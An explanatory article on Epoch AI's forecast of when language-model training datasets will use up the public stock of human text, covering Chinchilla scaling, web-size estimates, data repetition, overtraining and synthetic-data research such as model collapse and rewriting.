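# "Will We Run Out of Data?": Epoch AI's forecast of when language models will use up public human text

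## The question and Epoch AI's first forecast, 2022

*Will We Run Out of Data?* is a research paper that estimates when developers will be training language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on as much text as people have written and made public. Pablo Villalobos, Anson Ho, Jaime Sevilla, Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim and Marius Hobbhahn wrote it for Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. The amount of text used to train a model has been growing far faster than the public supply.

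Villalobos, Ho and colleagues posted a first version of the paper in October 2022 and rewrote it in June 2024, with a new method and a later forecast date. The rewritten version, *Position: Will we run out of data?* (2024), appeared that July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. It forecasts that if current trends continue, sometime between 2026 and 2032 developers will train models on datasets about as large as the whole stock of public human text.

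The word "Position" in the title refers to a track for position papers, which ICML introduced that year and expected to have an acceptance rate similar to the main track's. Wagstaff (2023), the track's chair, wrote in *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers* that reviewers would look above all for a compelling perspective that the field ought to hear more about. The usual standards for evidence and citation still applied. According to the review forms that ICML (2024) published, main-track reviewers graded the soundness of a paper's technical claims, while position-paper reviewers graded how well a paper supported its position, how much the topic mattered and whether it would start a useful discussion. ICML also told position-paper reviewers not to comment on whether they agreed. The forecast passed peer review, but a reviewer could accept it while doubting the dates.

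### Why larger models need more text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI counts one token as about 0.8 English words. The model consists of numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. Researchers call the average prediction error the loss. They measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), and training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP.

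A developer with a fixed computing budget therefore has to choose between a larger model and more training text. Until 2022 most chose the larger model. Kaplan and colleagues had advised in 2020 using a tenfold increase in computation to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as many tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, but all three were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

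Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the results in three different ways. One of the three was a formula for the loss:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that remains even for an ideal model, since nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. The second term is the error added by having too few parameters, and the third is the error added by training on too little text. For a given amount of computation, 6 × N × D, the number of tokens that gives the lowest loss is proportional to that amount raised to the power α/(α+β). Because α and β are nearly equal, this power is about one half. The three methods gave 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54, while Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.27.

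The best dataset size thus grows with the square root of computation, and the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with 1 billion parameters needs 1.21 × 10^20 FLOP and 20.2 billion tokens, while one with 10 billion parameters needs 1.23 × 10^22 FLOP and 205.1 billion tokens. The second model needs about 100 times the computation because both the model and its dataset are about 10 times larger.

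To test the rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same amount of computation as Gopher, which was four times the size. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, and it also beat the larger models on most other tests.

The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is less certain than the square-root relationship. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) repeats the derivation and traces the nearly constant ratio to the near-equality of α and β, which is an empirical finding. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the original study, cites a later result that better text may lower the ratio, which would make the supply of text last longer. Developers also often train small models on far more than 20 tokens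 per parameter because small models cost less to run after training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this practice as deliberate overtraining, and it would use up the supply sooner.

In a 2022 post titled "chinchilla's wild implications", the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist concluded that training data would soon become the bottleneck for larger language models. In the formula, if a developer has only D tokens, a bigger model shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the third unchanged, so no amount of computation can bring the loss below E + B/D^β. Under the new rule, a model about the size of Megatron-Turing NLG needed 11 trillion tokens, about forty times as many as its developers had used.

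### How the 2022 version arrived at its dates

How soon this would become a problem depended on how much text existed, which Epoch AI set out to estimate. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), the summary Epoch AI published in November 2022, starts from nostalgebraist's post. It projects how large training datasets will become and estimates how much text exists. The exhaustion date is the year in which the two curves cross.

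Epoch AI projected the size of datasets in two ways. The first extended the historical trend. An earlier Epoch AI study, *Trends in training dataset sizes*, had found that language datasets grew by 0.23 orders of magnitude a year from 1990 to 2022, doubling about every 15.8 months. The largest by then held about 2 trillion words. But Epoch AI suspected that this trend was misleading, because an abnormally large increase in computation had driven the past decade of growth. So the second projection estimated how much computation developers are likely to have in each future year and converted that into a dataset size with the rule of Hoffmann and colleagues.

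On the supply side they separated "low-quality" text, meaning more or less everything, from the "high-quality" text that developers actually preferred. For the first they built five models, each of which comes at the quantity from a different direction:

- **Recorded speech.** Each person speaks or writes 5,000 to 20,000 words a day, and some device records between 0.5% and 50% of them.
- **Internet users.** The world's population, times the share of people online, times 10,000 to 100,000 words a year for each user.
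- **Popular platforms.** Speech in YouTube videos, tweets and blog posts, on the assumption that together they make up 5% to 40% of the internet.
- **The indexed web.** Tens of billions of pages in search engines, at 500 to 50,000 words each.
- **Common Crawl.** The new text that this free public archive of web pages collects each year.

The ranges are very wide, and the result spans a factor of one thousand, from 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^16 words.

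Epoch AI estimated the stock of high-quality text by starting with the sources it could count. Public code repositories held 21 to 65 terabytes, about a quarter of it source code and the rest stored history, which gave 0.3 to 4.2 trillion "words" of code. Up to 170 million scientific papers at 6,000 words each gave 0.6 to 1 trillion, and digitized books gave 0.6 to 1.8 trillion. These three sources made up 30% to 50% of the high-quality text in existing training datasets, and filtered web text made up much of the rest. Epoch AI therefore scaled up the total to 9 trillion words, with an interval from 4.6 to 17 trillion, growing at 4% a year. Some of the inputs were rough, and an appendix note on one figure for the number of books published each year reads, "I don't trust this estimate."

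The table gives the resulting dates as Villalobos and colleagues published them, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Kind of data | Extending past growth | Projecting from computation |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 [2023.5 to 2025.7] | 2024.1 [2023.2 to 2025.3] |
| Low-quality text | 2032.4 [2028.4 to 2039.2] | 2040.5 [2034.6 to 2048.9] |
| Images | 2046 [2037 to 2062.8] | 2038.8 [2032 to 2049.8] |

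The date for high-quality text can be estimated with simple arithmetic. A dataset of 2 trillion words needs a little over two doublings to reach the stock of 9 trillion, which takes just under three years when datasets grow by about 70% a year. The stock grows too, but only by 4% a year, which hardly changes the result. Because demand grows exponentially, even a large error in the estimated supply moves the date by only a decade or so. The thousandfold uncertainty about low-quality text, for example, amounts to ten doublings, or about thirteen years. Whether the growth continues matters more, and the two columns, which treat it differently, are eight years apart for low-quality text.

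People have quoted this forecast with different dates, partly because of the paper's own wording. In its summary, high-quality text runs out "before 2026", which is roughly the upper end of the intervals, while the medians are in 2024. O'Brien (2024), in the Associated Press report *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out*, accordingly gives the old forecast as 2026, while others cite 2024. For low-quality text, the summary gives 2030 to 2050 but the full paper's conclusion gives 2030 to 2040, so the table is safer to quote.

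### What the authors doubted

Villalobos and colleagues said that all their conclusions rested on the "unrealistic assumptions" that trends in the use and production of data would continue and that nobody would make a major advance in learning more from less text. They did not present these dates as a prediction that progress would stop, and wrote that a better model would allow for such advances, synthetic data (training text written by a language model) and economic factors. Their examples of more efficient learning included EfficientZero, a system that learned to play Atari games from very little experience, though that task is very different from language. They also argued that unlabelled data had never been scarce before, so few people had tried hard to use less of it, and there were probably still easy ways to do so.

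Epoch AI thought its estimates for high-quality text were especially open to revision, because developers could trade some quality for quantity or learn to pick good documents out of low-quality text. It had spent less time on its image estimates than on those for text, so it trusted them less and advised readers to treat them as lower bounds.

Epoch AI put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training computation by 2040 at about 20%. This figure is the geometric mean of estimates from some members of the team, so it reflects their opinions rather than the model's output. It is less alarming than the forecast dates alone might suggest. Although the team expected high-quality text to run out within about two years, they thought a shortage of data probably would not slow scaling much.

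### Why the 2024 date did not survive

Epoch AI soon moved its date for using up high-quality text from 2024 to about 2028, for the kind of reason it had guessed would lead to a revision. It attributes the change to two results from 2023. Both research teams had cited the 2022 forecast as part of their motivation.

In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) tested the common belief that web pages alone would produce a worse model than a mix that included curated text, such as books, technical papers and selected conversations. They extracted the main text of each page in Common Crawl, kept only English, filtered out spam and boilerplate with simple rules, and removed duplicates much more strictly than others had done. This removed nearly 90% of the documents but left 5 trillion tokens, even though they had deliberately excluded Wikipedia and other well-known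 good sources. Models trained on this text alone beat models trained with equal computation on The Pile, a standard curated dataset, and matched the GPT-3 series. The models they trained on it for release were small, with 1.3 and 7.5 billion parameters, so the result did not show whether web text alone would be enough for the largest models.

The 2022 forecast added up books, papers and code, and included web text only in proportion to them, so these scarce sources limited the total. If filtered web text is enough to train a model by itself, the proportion no longer matters and the stock becomes the much larger web. Epoch AI raised its estimate of high-quality text about fivefold for this reason.

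The other result concerned repeated training data. Most developers had trained large models on a single pass through the dataset, and the 2022 forecast counted each text once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and up to 1,500 passes, to measure how much additional passes improve a model. In one comparison, they trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on 44 billion tokens four times over. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained once on 178 billion unique tokens.

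They summarized the decline in a formula. If a dataset has U tokens and the model sees it R more times after the first pass, the training is worth as much as

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

fresh tokens, where R* is a constant that they measured at about 15. Four passes (R = 3) come out at 3.7 times U, so the repeated text is nearly as good as new. Sixteen passes come out at about 10.5 times U. Beyond that the gains fade fast, and no number of passes can make the dataset worth more than 16 times its size. Epoch AI took the practical benefit to be a factor of 2 to 5.

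Together the two corrections multiply the old stock, which Epoch AI gives as about 10 trillion tokens, by between 10 and 25. At the 2022 rate of growth, that is between three and five doublings, which postpones the crossing by only four and a half to six years.

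## The 2024 paper: how much text there is and when it would be used up

For the 2024 version, Villalobos and colleagues measured the web directly instead of adding up books, papers and code. They multiplied the estimated number of web pages by the average amount of text on a page, subtracted the low-quality text, and added the gain from training on the same text more than once.

### Counting the pages

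Google does not publish the size of its index, the list of pages its search engine can return, so Villalobos and colleagues inferred it from search results. They used a method from *Estimating search engine index size variability* by van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder (2016), which combines the number of pages Google reports for a word with the share of pages containing that word in a reference collection. In an example from *daily estimated size of the World Wide Web*, a running count that one of the method's inventors keeps online, "the" appears on about 60% of the reference pages. If Google reports 14.1 billion pages with "the", the whole index should hold about 23.6 billion.

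An estimate based on a single word is noisy, because the word's frequency differs from one collection to another. Van den Bosch and colleagues therefore averaged over 28 "pivot words", from "and" and "of" to "basketball" and "reticular". Villalobos and colleagues used 100 words, spread evenly from common to rare on a logarithmic scale, and took the words' frequencies from RefinedWeb, the filtered web dataset that Penedo and colleagues built. The median of the 100 estimates was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 to 1,200 billion.

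The average page in Common Crawl has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. The raw stock is then

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

The published median is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion. Both come from a simulation that draws each input at random from its range. The simulated median is a little higher than the simple product, probably because the ranges are lopsided (a token can take 2 to 5 bytes).

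The least reliable input to the estimate is the number of results Google reports. Van den Bosch and colleagues followed Google and Bing for nine years and found that their estimates swung widely. They traced much of this, and perhaps all of it, to changes in the search engines' own infrastructure, and concluded that one-off estimates of the indexed web were doubtful. Epoch AI's estimate is a one-off, and it relies on Google's interface for programmers, which reports about twice as many results as the ordinary search page for the same words. That doubling is too small to explain the whole gap between the earlier study's tens of billions of pages and Epoch AI's 250 billion, though Villalobos and colleagues give it as the main reason.

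Testimony in the US government's antitrust case against Google provides some outside support. A lawyer asked Pandu Nayak, Google's vice-president of search, whether the company's index held about 400 billion documents in 2020. He answered, "I don't know the specific number, but maybe" (transcript in The Capitol Forum, 2023). With 400 billion pages, the same multiplication gives 700 trillion tokens, well inside Epoch AI's interval.

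Villalobos and colleagues made two other estimates, one that should be lower than their estimate for the indexed web and one that should be higher.

| What it covers | Median, trillion tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web, including pages that search engines cannot reach | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |

The Common Crawl figure is the most certain, since anyone can download the archive. It holds 75 billion unique addresses, which at 7,000 bytes each come to 131 trillion tokens. For the whole web, Villalobos and colleagues used user statistics from the large online platforms instead of page counts. They estimated that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. To get a total, they assumed that the average user had always written the same amount, scaled the 2024 figure by the number of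 internet users in each earlier year, and added up the years. The total equals roughly ten years of uploads at the 2024 rate. Much of this text is private, so the total is only an upper limit for the indexed web.

### An index that has not grown

A forecast for 2028 also requires a growth rate for the amount of text, and the evidence on that rate conflicts. Pivot-word estimates show Google's index staying about the same size for a decade, but the number of internet users has kept rising and people create new pages every day.

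Villalobos and colleagues offer three explanations. Old pages may disappear about as fast as new ones appear, since studies find that 2% to 16% of links stop working each year. The estimates may miss growth outside the West, where most new internet users live. Or Google may keep its index within a fixed size to save money. Nayak's testimony supports this last explanation. In the passages quoted in *How Many Pages Is Google's Search Index Size?*, a page by the search-marketing consultancy Zyppy, Nayak said documents had become larger and Google stored more data about each one, so the same storage held fewer of them. The index had shrunk for a time.

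If Google's storage budget sets the size of the index, the index is a poor guide to how fast people produce text. Villalobos and colleagues reply that pages missing from search engines are mostly low-quality and that filters would remove them anyway. This is plausible for spam, but they do not say how much good text Google leaves out because of cost.

The paper uses only indirect evidence to estimate the growth rate. Internet traffic grew by 24% in 2016, but most traffic comes from people reading or watching, so this is only an upper limit. The number of users grows by 2% to 4% a year. If new pages exactly replace the lost ones, they might be appearing at about 10% a year. A much faster rate would mean that the average person publishes more each year, but the number of tweets per user has been roughly constant. The paper settles on a range of 0% to 10% a year, based on judgement.

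### From the raw stock to the effective stock

Much of this text is of little use for training. Villalobos and colleagues had no standard measure of quality, so they considered one dataset better than another of similar size if it produced a better model. They looked at how much web text researchers could discard without making their models worse, and concluded with 95% confidence that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text.

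They based the range on two studies. One was RefinedWeb, where they put the share removed by quality filters at about 30%, but Penedo and colleagues' RefinedWeb paper reports about half.

In the other study, *When Less is More* (2023), Marion, Wang and colleagues scored passages from Common Crawl by perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, and trained new models on only part of the data. Training on the middle half of the scores, which left out the most and least predictable passages, worked best. The result was 0.97% better than training on everything, and the middle 30% did almost as well. Most of these models had only 124 million parameters and the largest had 1.5 billion, so the experiment does not show how much data could be discarded when training a frontier model without making it worse.

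Marion and colleagues drew a random 20% of the original data to save computation. Villalobos and colleagues also appear to have misread this step as ordinary filtering. They therefore describe the best half of that sample as 10% of the original data, which is the lower end of their range.

Two of the forecast's own sources illustrate the lack of an agreed measure. Muennighoff and colleagues used a model trained on Wikipedia to measure perplexity, kept the quarter of their text with the lowest scores, and found that this helped. Marion and colleagues used models trained on web text and found that the lowest-perplexity passages were a worse choice than the middle ones.

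The range of 10% to 40% applies to deduplicated text, but the raw stock counts pages, and different pages often carry the same text. Penedo and colleagues found that removing duplicates halved the text that remained after filtering. Their final dataset contains 5 trillion tokens of English from Common Crawl, where about 45% of pages are in English, so treating every language the same way might yield roughly 11 trillion. That is between 8% and 9% of Common Crawl's 130 trillion tokens, just below the bottom of Epoch AI's range. This rough estimate is conservative because their selection was strict, but it suggests that the middle of the range is on the high side.

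Repeated passes have the opposite effect. Muennighoff and colleagues derived their formula from the assumption that each further pass is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. When they fitted it to 182 of their training runs, that fraction was about 94%, and R*, the constant that limits the total gain, was 15.4. A simpler version of the formula, in which repeated text loses value but surplus parameters do not, fitted slightly worse and gave an R* of 2.9. These two values of R* are probably the source of the maximum gain of "between 3x and 15x" that Villalobos and colleagues cite.

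Villalobos and colleagues cut the upper end to 5 because they thought a gain of 15 was unrealistic. Developers would need a very large number of passes over the data to reach 15, and they usually make between one and four. With R* at about 15, a gain of 3 to 5 takes three to six passes.

It is less clear that this holds at the scale of the forecast. The experiments stopped at 9 billion parameters and 178 billion unique tokens, and the forecast applies their result to a dataset more than 500 times as large. Penedo and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hernandez and colleagues as a warning that models with over 100 billion parameters may perform worse after even a few passes over the data. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that Hernandez and colleagues repeated a small part of the data many times rather than the whole dataset.

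With a middle value for each adjustment, the effective stock is

510 trillion × 0.2 × 4 ≈ 400 trillion tokens.

The two curves in the paper cross at 400 trillion tokens. The better-known figure is 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. It comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), the summary Epoch AI published online that June. Two differences probably account for the gap. The summary uses a gain from repeated passes of 2 to 5 rather than 3 to 5, which lowers the middle value to about 3.2 and the stock to about 320 trillion. Also, 300 trillion is the stock in 2024, while 400 trillion is the projected stock in 2028. The choice of figure has little effect on the forecast date, because datasets growing at the rate Epoch AI projects would go from 300 to 400 trillion tokens in about four months.

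### How fast datasets grow

Villalobos and colleagues again projected demand in two ways. One was to extend the historical trend, for which they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of dataset size for about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024. Datasets had grown about 2.4-fold a year (0.38 orders of magnitude, with a 95% interval from 0.27 to 0.48). The largest known datasets in early 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens. Databricks had trained DBRX on 12 trillion and Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

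Going from 15 trillion to 400 trillion tokens is a 27-fold increase, or 1.43 orders of magnitude. At 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, this takes about three years and nine months, so a dataset would reach that size at the beginning of 2028, counting from Meta's release of Llama 3 in April 2024. The 400 trillion figure includes repeated passes over the same text. There are only about 100 trillion unique tokens of sufficient quality, and on the same trend a dataset would reach that size in the middle of 2026.

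The second projection starts from computation, C. With 20 tokens per parameter, the rule C = 6 × N × D becomes

D = √(20C/6).

For training compute, C, Villalobos and colleagues used an earlier Epoch AI projection of the largest training runs, which allows for limits on spending and technology. GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, whose developers did not disclose their datasets, each took an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The formula gives about 13 trillion tokens for each, in line with the largest known datasets. A run a thousand times larger, at 5 × 10^28 FLOP, would need about 400 trillion tokens, which equals the effective stock.

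The two projections agree closely until about 2030, when the one based on computation starts to slow. Villalobos and colleagues considered the historical trend simpler but hard to reconcile with the limits on computing power, and weighted the two projections equally. The median date for full use of the stock is 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. The interval extends further after the median than before it, probably because of the expected slowdown in computation.

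### Whether errors in supply matter

Villalobos and colleagues answer most doubts about the stock of text by pointing to how fast demand grows. They calculate that if the web grew by 20% a year instead of 10%, it would hold 0.4 orders of magnitude more text after ten years, and that training datasets grow by that much in about a year at their current pace. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) similarly compares the growth of web data, which is roughly linear according to Common Crawl's statistics, with that of training computation, which is exponential.

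The table applies the same arithmetic to the other uncertain inputs, dividing each one, in orders of magnitude, by the growth rate of 0.38 a year.

| Uncertain input | Effect on the stock | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Google's search page instead of its programming interface | halves it | 10 months earlier |
| English makes up 20% of the web, as one observatory estimates, and not 45% | 2.25 times larger | 11 months later |
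| Share of text worth keeping, 10% or 40% | factor of 4 | 19 months |
| Gain from repeated passes, 3 or 5 | factor of 1.7 | 7 months |
| Raw stock, from one end of its 95% interval to the other | factor of 16 | 3 years and 2 months |

So none of these errors alone would move the date far beyond the published range. But several errors in the same direction could add up, and the reply only works while demand keeps growing this fast. If datasets grew half as fast, every shift in the table would be twice as long. Slower growth would also delay the date itself. In 2022 Epoch AI measured growth of 0.23 orders of magnitude a year over a longer period. At that pace, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens would take more than six years to reach 400 trillion, which puts the date in 2030.

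### Overtraining

The median date assumes compute-optimal training, but many developers overtrain their models to make them cheaper to run. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on 214 tokens per parameter, about 11 times the optimal ratio. The ratio for the 8-billion-parameter version was nearly 100 times the optimal one.

For a fixed amount of computation, training at k times the optimal ratio of text to parameters takes √k times as much text, because the model gets smaller as the dataset grows. Overtraining by a factor of 5 therefore takes 2.2 times as much text. That is a little less than a year's growth in dataset size at the historical rate, so Villalobos and colleagues move the date from 2028 to 2027. Overtraining by a factor of 100 takes ten times as much text and would use up the stock by 2025.

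To judge how much overtraining to expect, they modelled a developer that wants the highest profit from a fixed computing budget. The developer chooses the number of parameters N, the dataset size D and the price P of each token the model generates for customers. Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP, so if customers buy I tokens, the profit is

I × (P − 2N) − 6ND,

and training and use together must stay within the budget. How much customers buy depends on the model's quality and its price:

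I = I₀ × L^(−r) × P^(−h).

L is the part of the loss that a better model could remove. The exponent r sets how strongly demand responds to quality, and h sets how strongly it responds to price. Villalobos and colleagues reasoned that r has to be about 7 or more for larger training runs to bring in more profit, because L falls only slowly as computation grows. They also reasoned that h should be above 1, since customers usually spend less in total on a good when its price goes up.

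With r = 7 and h = 1.1, the most profitable model is close to compute-optimal. If h rises to 2, the best choice is to overtrain by a factor of about 5. With r = 10 and h = 2.4, the best factor is about 100 for a model the size of GPT-4, and higher for larger models. Small changes in r and h, which nobody has measured, can therefore shift the result from little or no overtraining to the most extreme case. The calculation also leaves out the cost of collecting text, which would presumably rise as text became scarce and make overtraining less attractive.

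Villalobos and colleagues called overtraining by a factor of 5 reasonable but kept compute-optimal training as their main case. They were mostly interested in the most capable models, which developers tend to overtrain less than small ones because the extra training costs so much. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 had already been overtrained by more than a factor of 5 when the paper came out.

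## Ways past the limit: what the paper proposed and what later experiments found

Villalobos and colleagues expected that within a decade developers would no longer improve models mainly by adding more public human text. They did not expect AI progress to stop when the text runs out, and they end the paper by calling it "likely that we will be able to overcome this bottleneck", a judgement that many summaries of the forecast leave out.

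"Will We Run Out of Data?" proposes using text written by models, other kinds of data, and methods that learn more from the same text, but it describes its arguments about new sources as mostly qualitative. Later experiments have quantified several of these ideas, and the forecast's growth rate provides a way to compare them. If datasets grow by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, doubling the effective stock delays its full use by about nine and a half months, and a tenfold increase delays it by about two years and eight months.

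Paying people to write more would add little text for the money. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day, every day for a year, would produce about 70 trillion words. Common Crawl already holds about 100 trillion, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Model-written text and model collapse

Models can write text far more cheaply than people can. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone generated 100 billion words a day in 2024. That is 36.5 trillion words a year, or about 46 trillion tokens, three times the size of Llama 3's training dataset. But it is unclear whether a model learns anything useful from such text.

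The best-known reason for doubt about training on model-written text is model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied a series of models in which the first trains on human text and each later one trains on text generated by the model before it. They name three sources of error that build up over the generations: each dataset is a finite sample, a model cannot represent every pattern in its data, and the training procedure is imperfect.

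The first of these is enough to cause collapse. If a word makes up one millionth of the text and a model writes a million words for its successor, the chance that the word never appears is about 37%. If it is missing, the next model isn't trained on it and cannot pass it on. Rare words and facts therefore disappear first, and after enough generations almost no variety remains. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) calculated how fast this happens in simple statistical models and found that the time until a word vanishes is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text.

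Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They first trained it further on Wikipedia articles, which improved its perplexity on such text from 115 to 34 (lower is better). They then had the model continue every 64-token block of the training set and trained the next generation on the resulting artificial dataset, which was the same size as the original. Later generations did worse and produced some odd text that the first model would never have written. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round, performance declined only slightly.

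Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers have no reason to throw the human text away. They trained sequences of small models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on children's stories. The error rose from one generation to the next when each model's output replaced the previous dataset, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to all the earlier data. The larger amount of data does not explain the difference, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when they were trained on a purely synthetic dataset that grew at the same pace.

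They also proved the result for a simplified linear model. If new data replace the old, each generation adds about the same amount of error, and the total grows without limit. When the data accumulate instead, each generation's output is a shrinking share of the whole, and the error added by generation i falls as 1/i². The total error then stays bounded, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64. The experimental results were weaker for image models, whose error kept rising even with accumulation, though much more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the test did not begin with human writing.

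*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this, because it proves that the harm generally persists in a mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. But its comparison holds the total amount of data fixed, so every synthetic example replaces a real one. A developer who has used up the human text is instead deciding whether to add synthetic text to it. The proof is therefore a good reason to think synthetic text is less useful than human text, but a weaker reason to leave synthetic text out.

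### Rewriting human text

Developers have mostly avoided the problem by having models rewrite human documents, so the facts still come from people. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025), on a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, compares rewriting text with repeating it. Moonshot's researchers continued training an early version of the model on Wikipedia text in three ways and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

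| Training text | Passes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.94% |

The model therefore learned more from ten different wordings of a text than from reading one wording ten times. In the actual training run, Moonshot rewrote each body of text at most twice. The report lists factual errors in the rewritten text and the difficulty of scaling up as open problems.

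A larger study, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), measured how much faster models learn from rewritten text. It trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text needed only a fifth to a tenth as much training to reach the same loss as models trained on web text alone. Rewritten text alone was no better than web text, and "textbooks" that a model wrote from scratch were clearly worse. Training on rewritten text showed no sign of collapse, but the textbook mixtures showed some of the patterns that the theory predicts.

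*BeyondWeb* (2025), a study by the data-curation company DatologyAI, reports a similar gain. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 60% web text and 40% rewritten text needed 23 billion tokens to match the result of training on 180 billion tokens of web text, a 7.7-fold speedup.

Both comparisons favor the synthetic text. Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web pages as their baseline, so part of the gain may come from cleaning up bad pages, which ordinary filtering also does. DatologyAI made its product by rewriting documents from a high-quality subset of one dataset, then compared it with a different dataset that was only lightly filtered.

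The advantage of rewritten text shrinks against a better baseline. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) generated over a trillion tokens and trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on an even mix of rewritten and filtered web text. A model trained only on the best web dataset averaged 13.8 across 12 tests. Only one of eight rewriting instructions taken from earlier studies beat that score. Turning documents into mathematical word problems worked best, with a score of 15.3. A rewriting model with 1 billion parameters did as well as one with 27 billion, which suggests that the benefit comes largely from the new format rather than from knowledge that a stronger model adds.

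The researchers in these experiments could always draw on more web pages, so the speedups don't measure how far rewriting would stretch a stock of text that has run out. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, using only 200 million tokens of web text but unlimited computation. They had a separate model rewrite every document up to 32 times. This worked as well as having 1.48 times as much real text, and more versions would probably have added little. Joining the versions of a document into one long "megadoc" raised the factor to 1.64, and inserting explanations between its parts raised it to 1.80.

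At the forecast's rate of growth, a factor of 1.48 would delay the limit by about five months, and a factor of 1.80 by about eight. These estimates may be too high, because the rewriting model, Llama 3.1, was itself trained on trillions of tokens of other text. Kim and colleagues argue that this does not explain the whole gain, partly because more capable student models benefited more.

A more radical approach uses no ordinary web text. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens that models generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH came within 5 percentage points of Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice tests and within 1 point on open-ended ones, although Qwen3-0.6B, which is similar in size, was trained on hundreds of times more tokens. The SYNTH model fell well behind on tests of broad web knowledge. In the comparison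 by Niklaus and colleagues, SYNTH scored only 10.0, far below the best web text.

### Problems with checkable answers

Villalobos and colleagues were most optimistic about synthetic data in mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can check the result. Their examples were AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry, which learned to solve geometry problems using only generated examples.

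Language models now learn in a similar way through reinforcement learning. The model receives a problem and writes many attempts at a solution. A program checks each attempt, for example by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code against a set of tests. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. The model writes its own training text, but the program adds information the model did not have about which attempts were right, so wrong answers need not build up as they do in the collapse experiments.

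*Kimi k1.5* (2025), an earlier Moonshot report, presents reinforcement learning as an answer to the shortage. It argues that pretraining is limited by the supply of text, but a model can add to its own training data by exploring and receiving rewards. For the model's successor, Moonshot also generated the problems. *Kimi K2* describes a pipeline that created software tools, tasks and simulated users of those tools, and produced records of successful work, which are rare in human text.

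The 2024 paper questioned whether this would extend to tasks such as ordinary writing, where no program can check whether an answer is good. Moonshot had the model grade its own answers to such tasks against written criteria, so the training signal depends on the model's judgement. Reinforcement learning also starts from a model that can already solve some of the problems, and Kimi K2 gained that ability from pretraining on 15.5 trillion tokens. So far the method has added to pretraining without removing the need for it.

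### More computation on the same text

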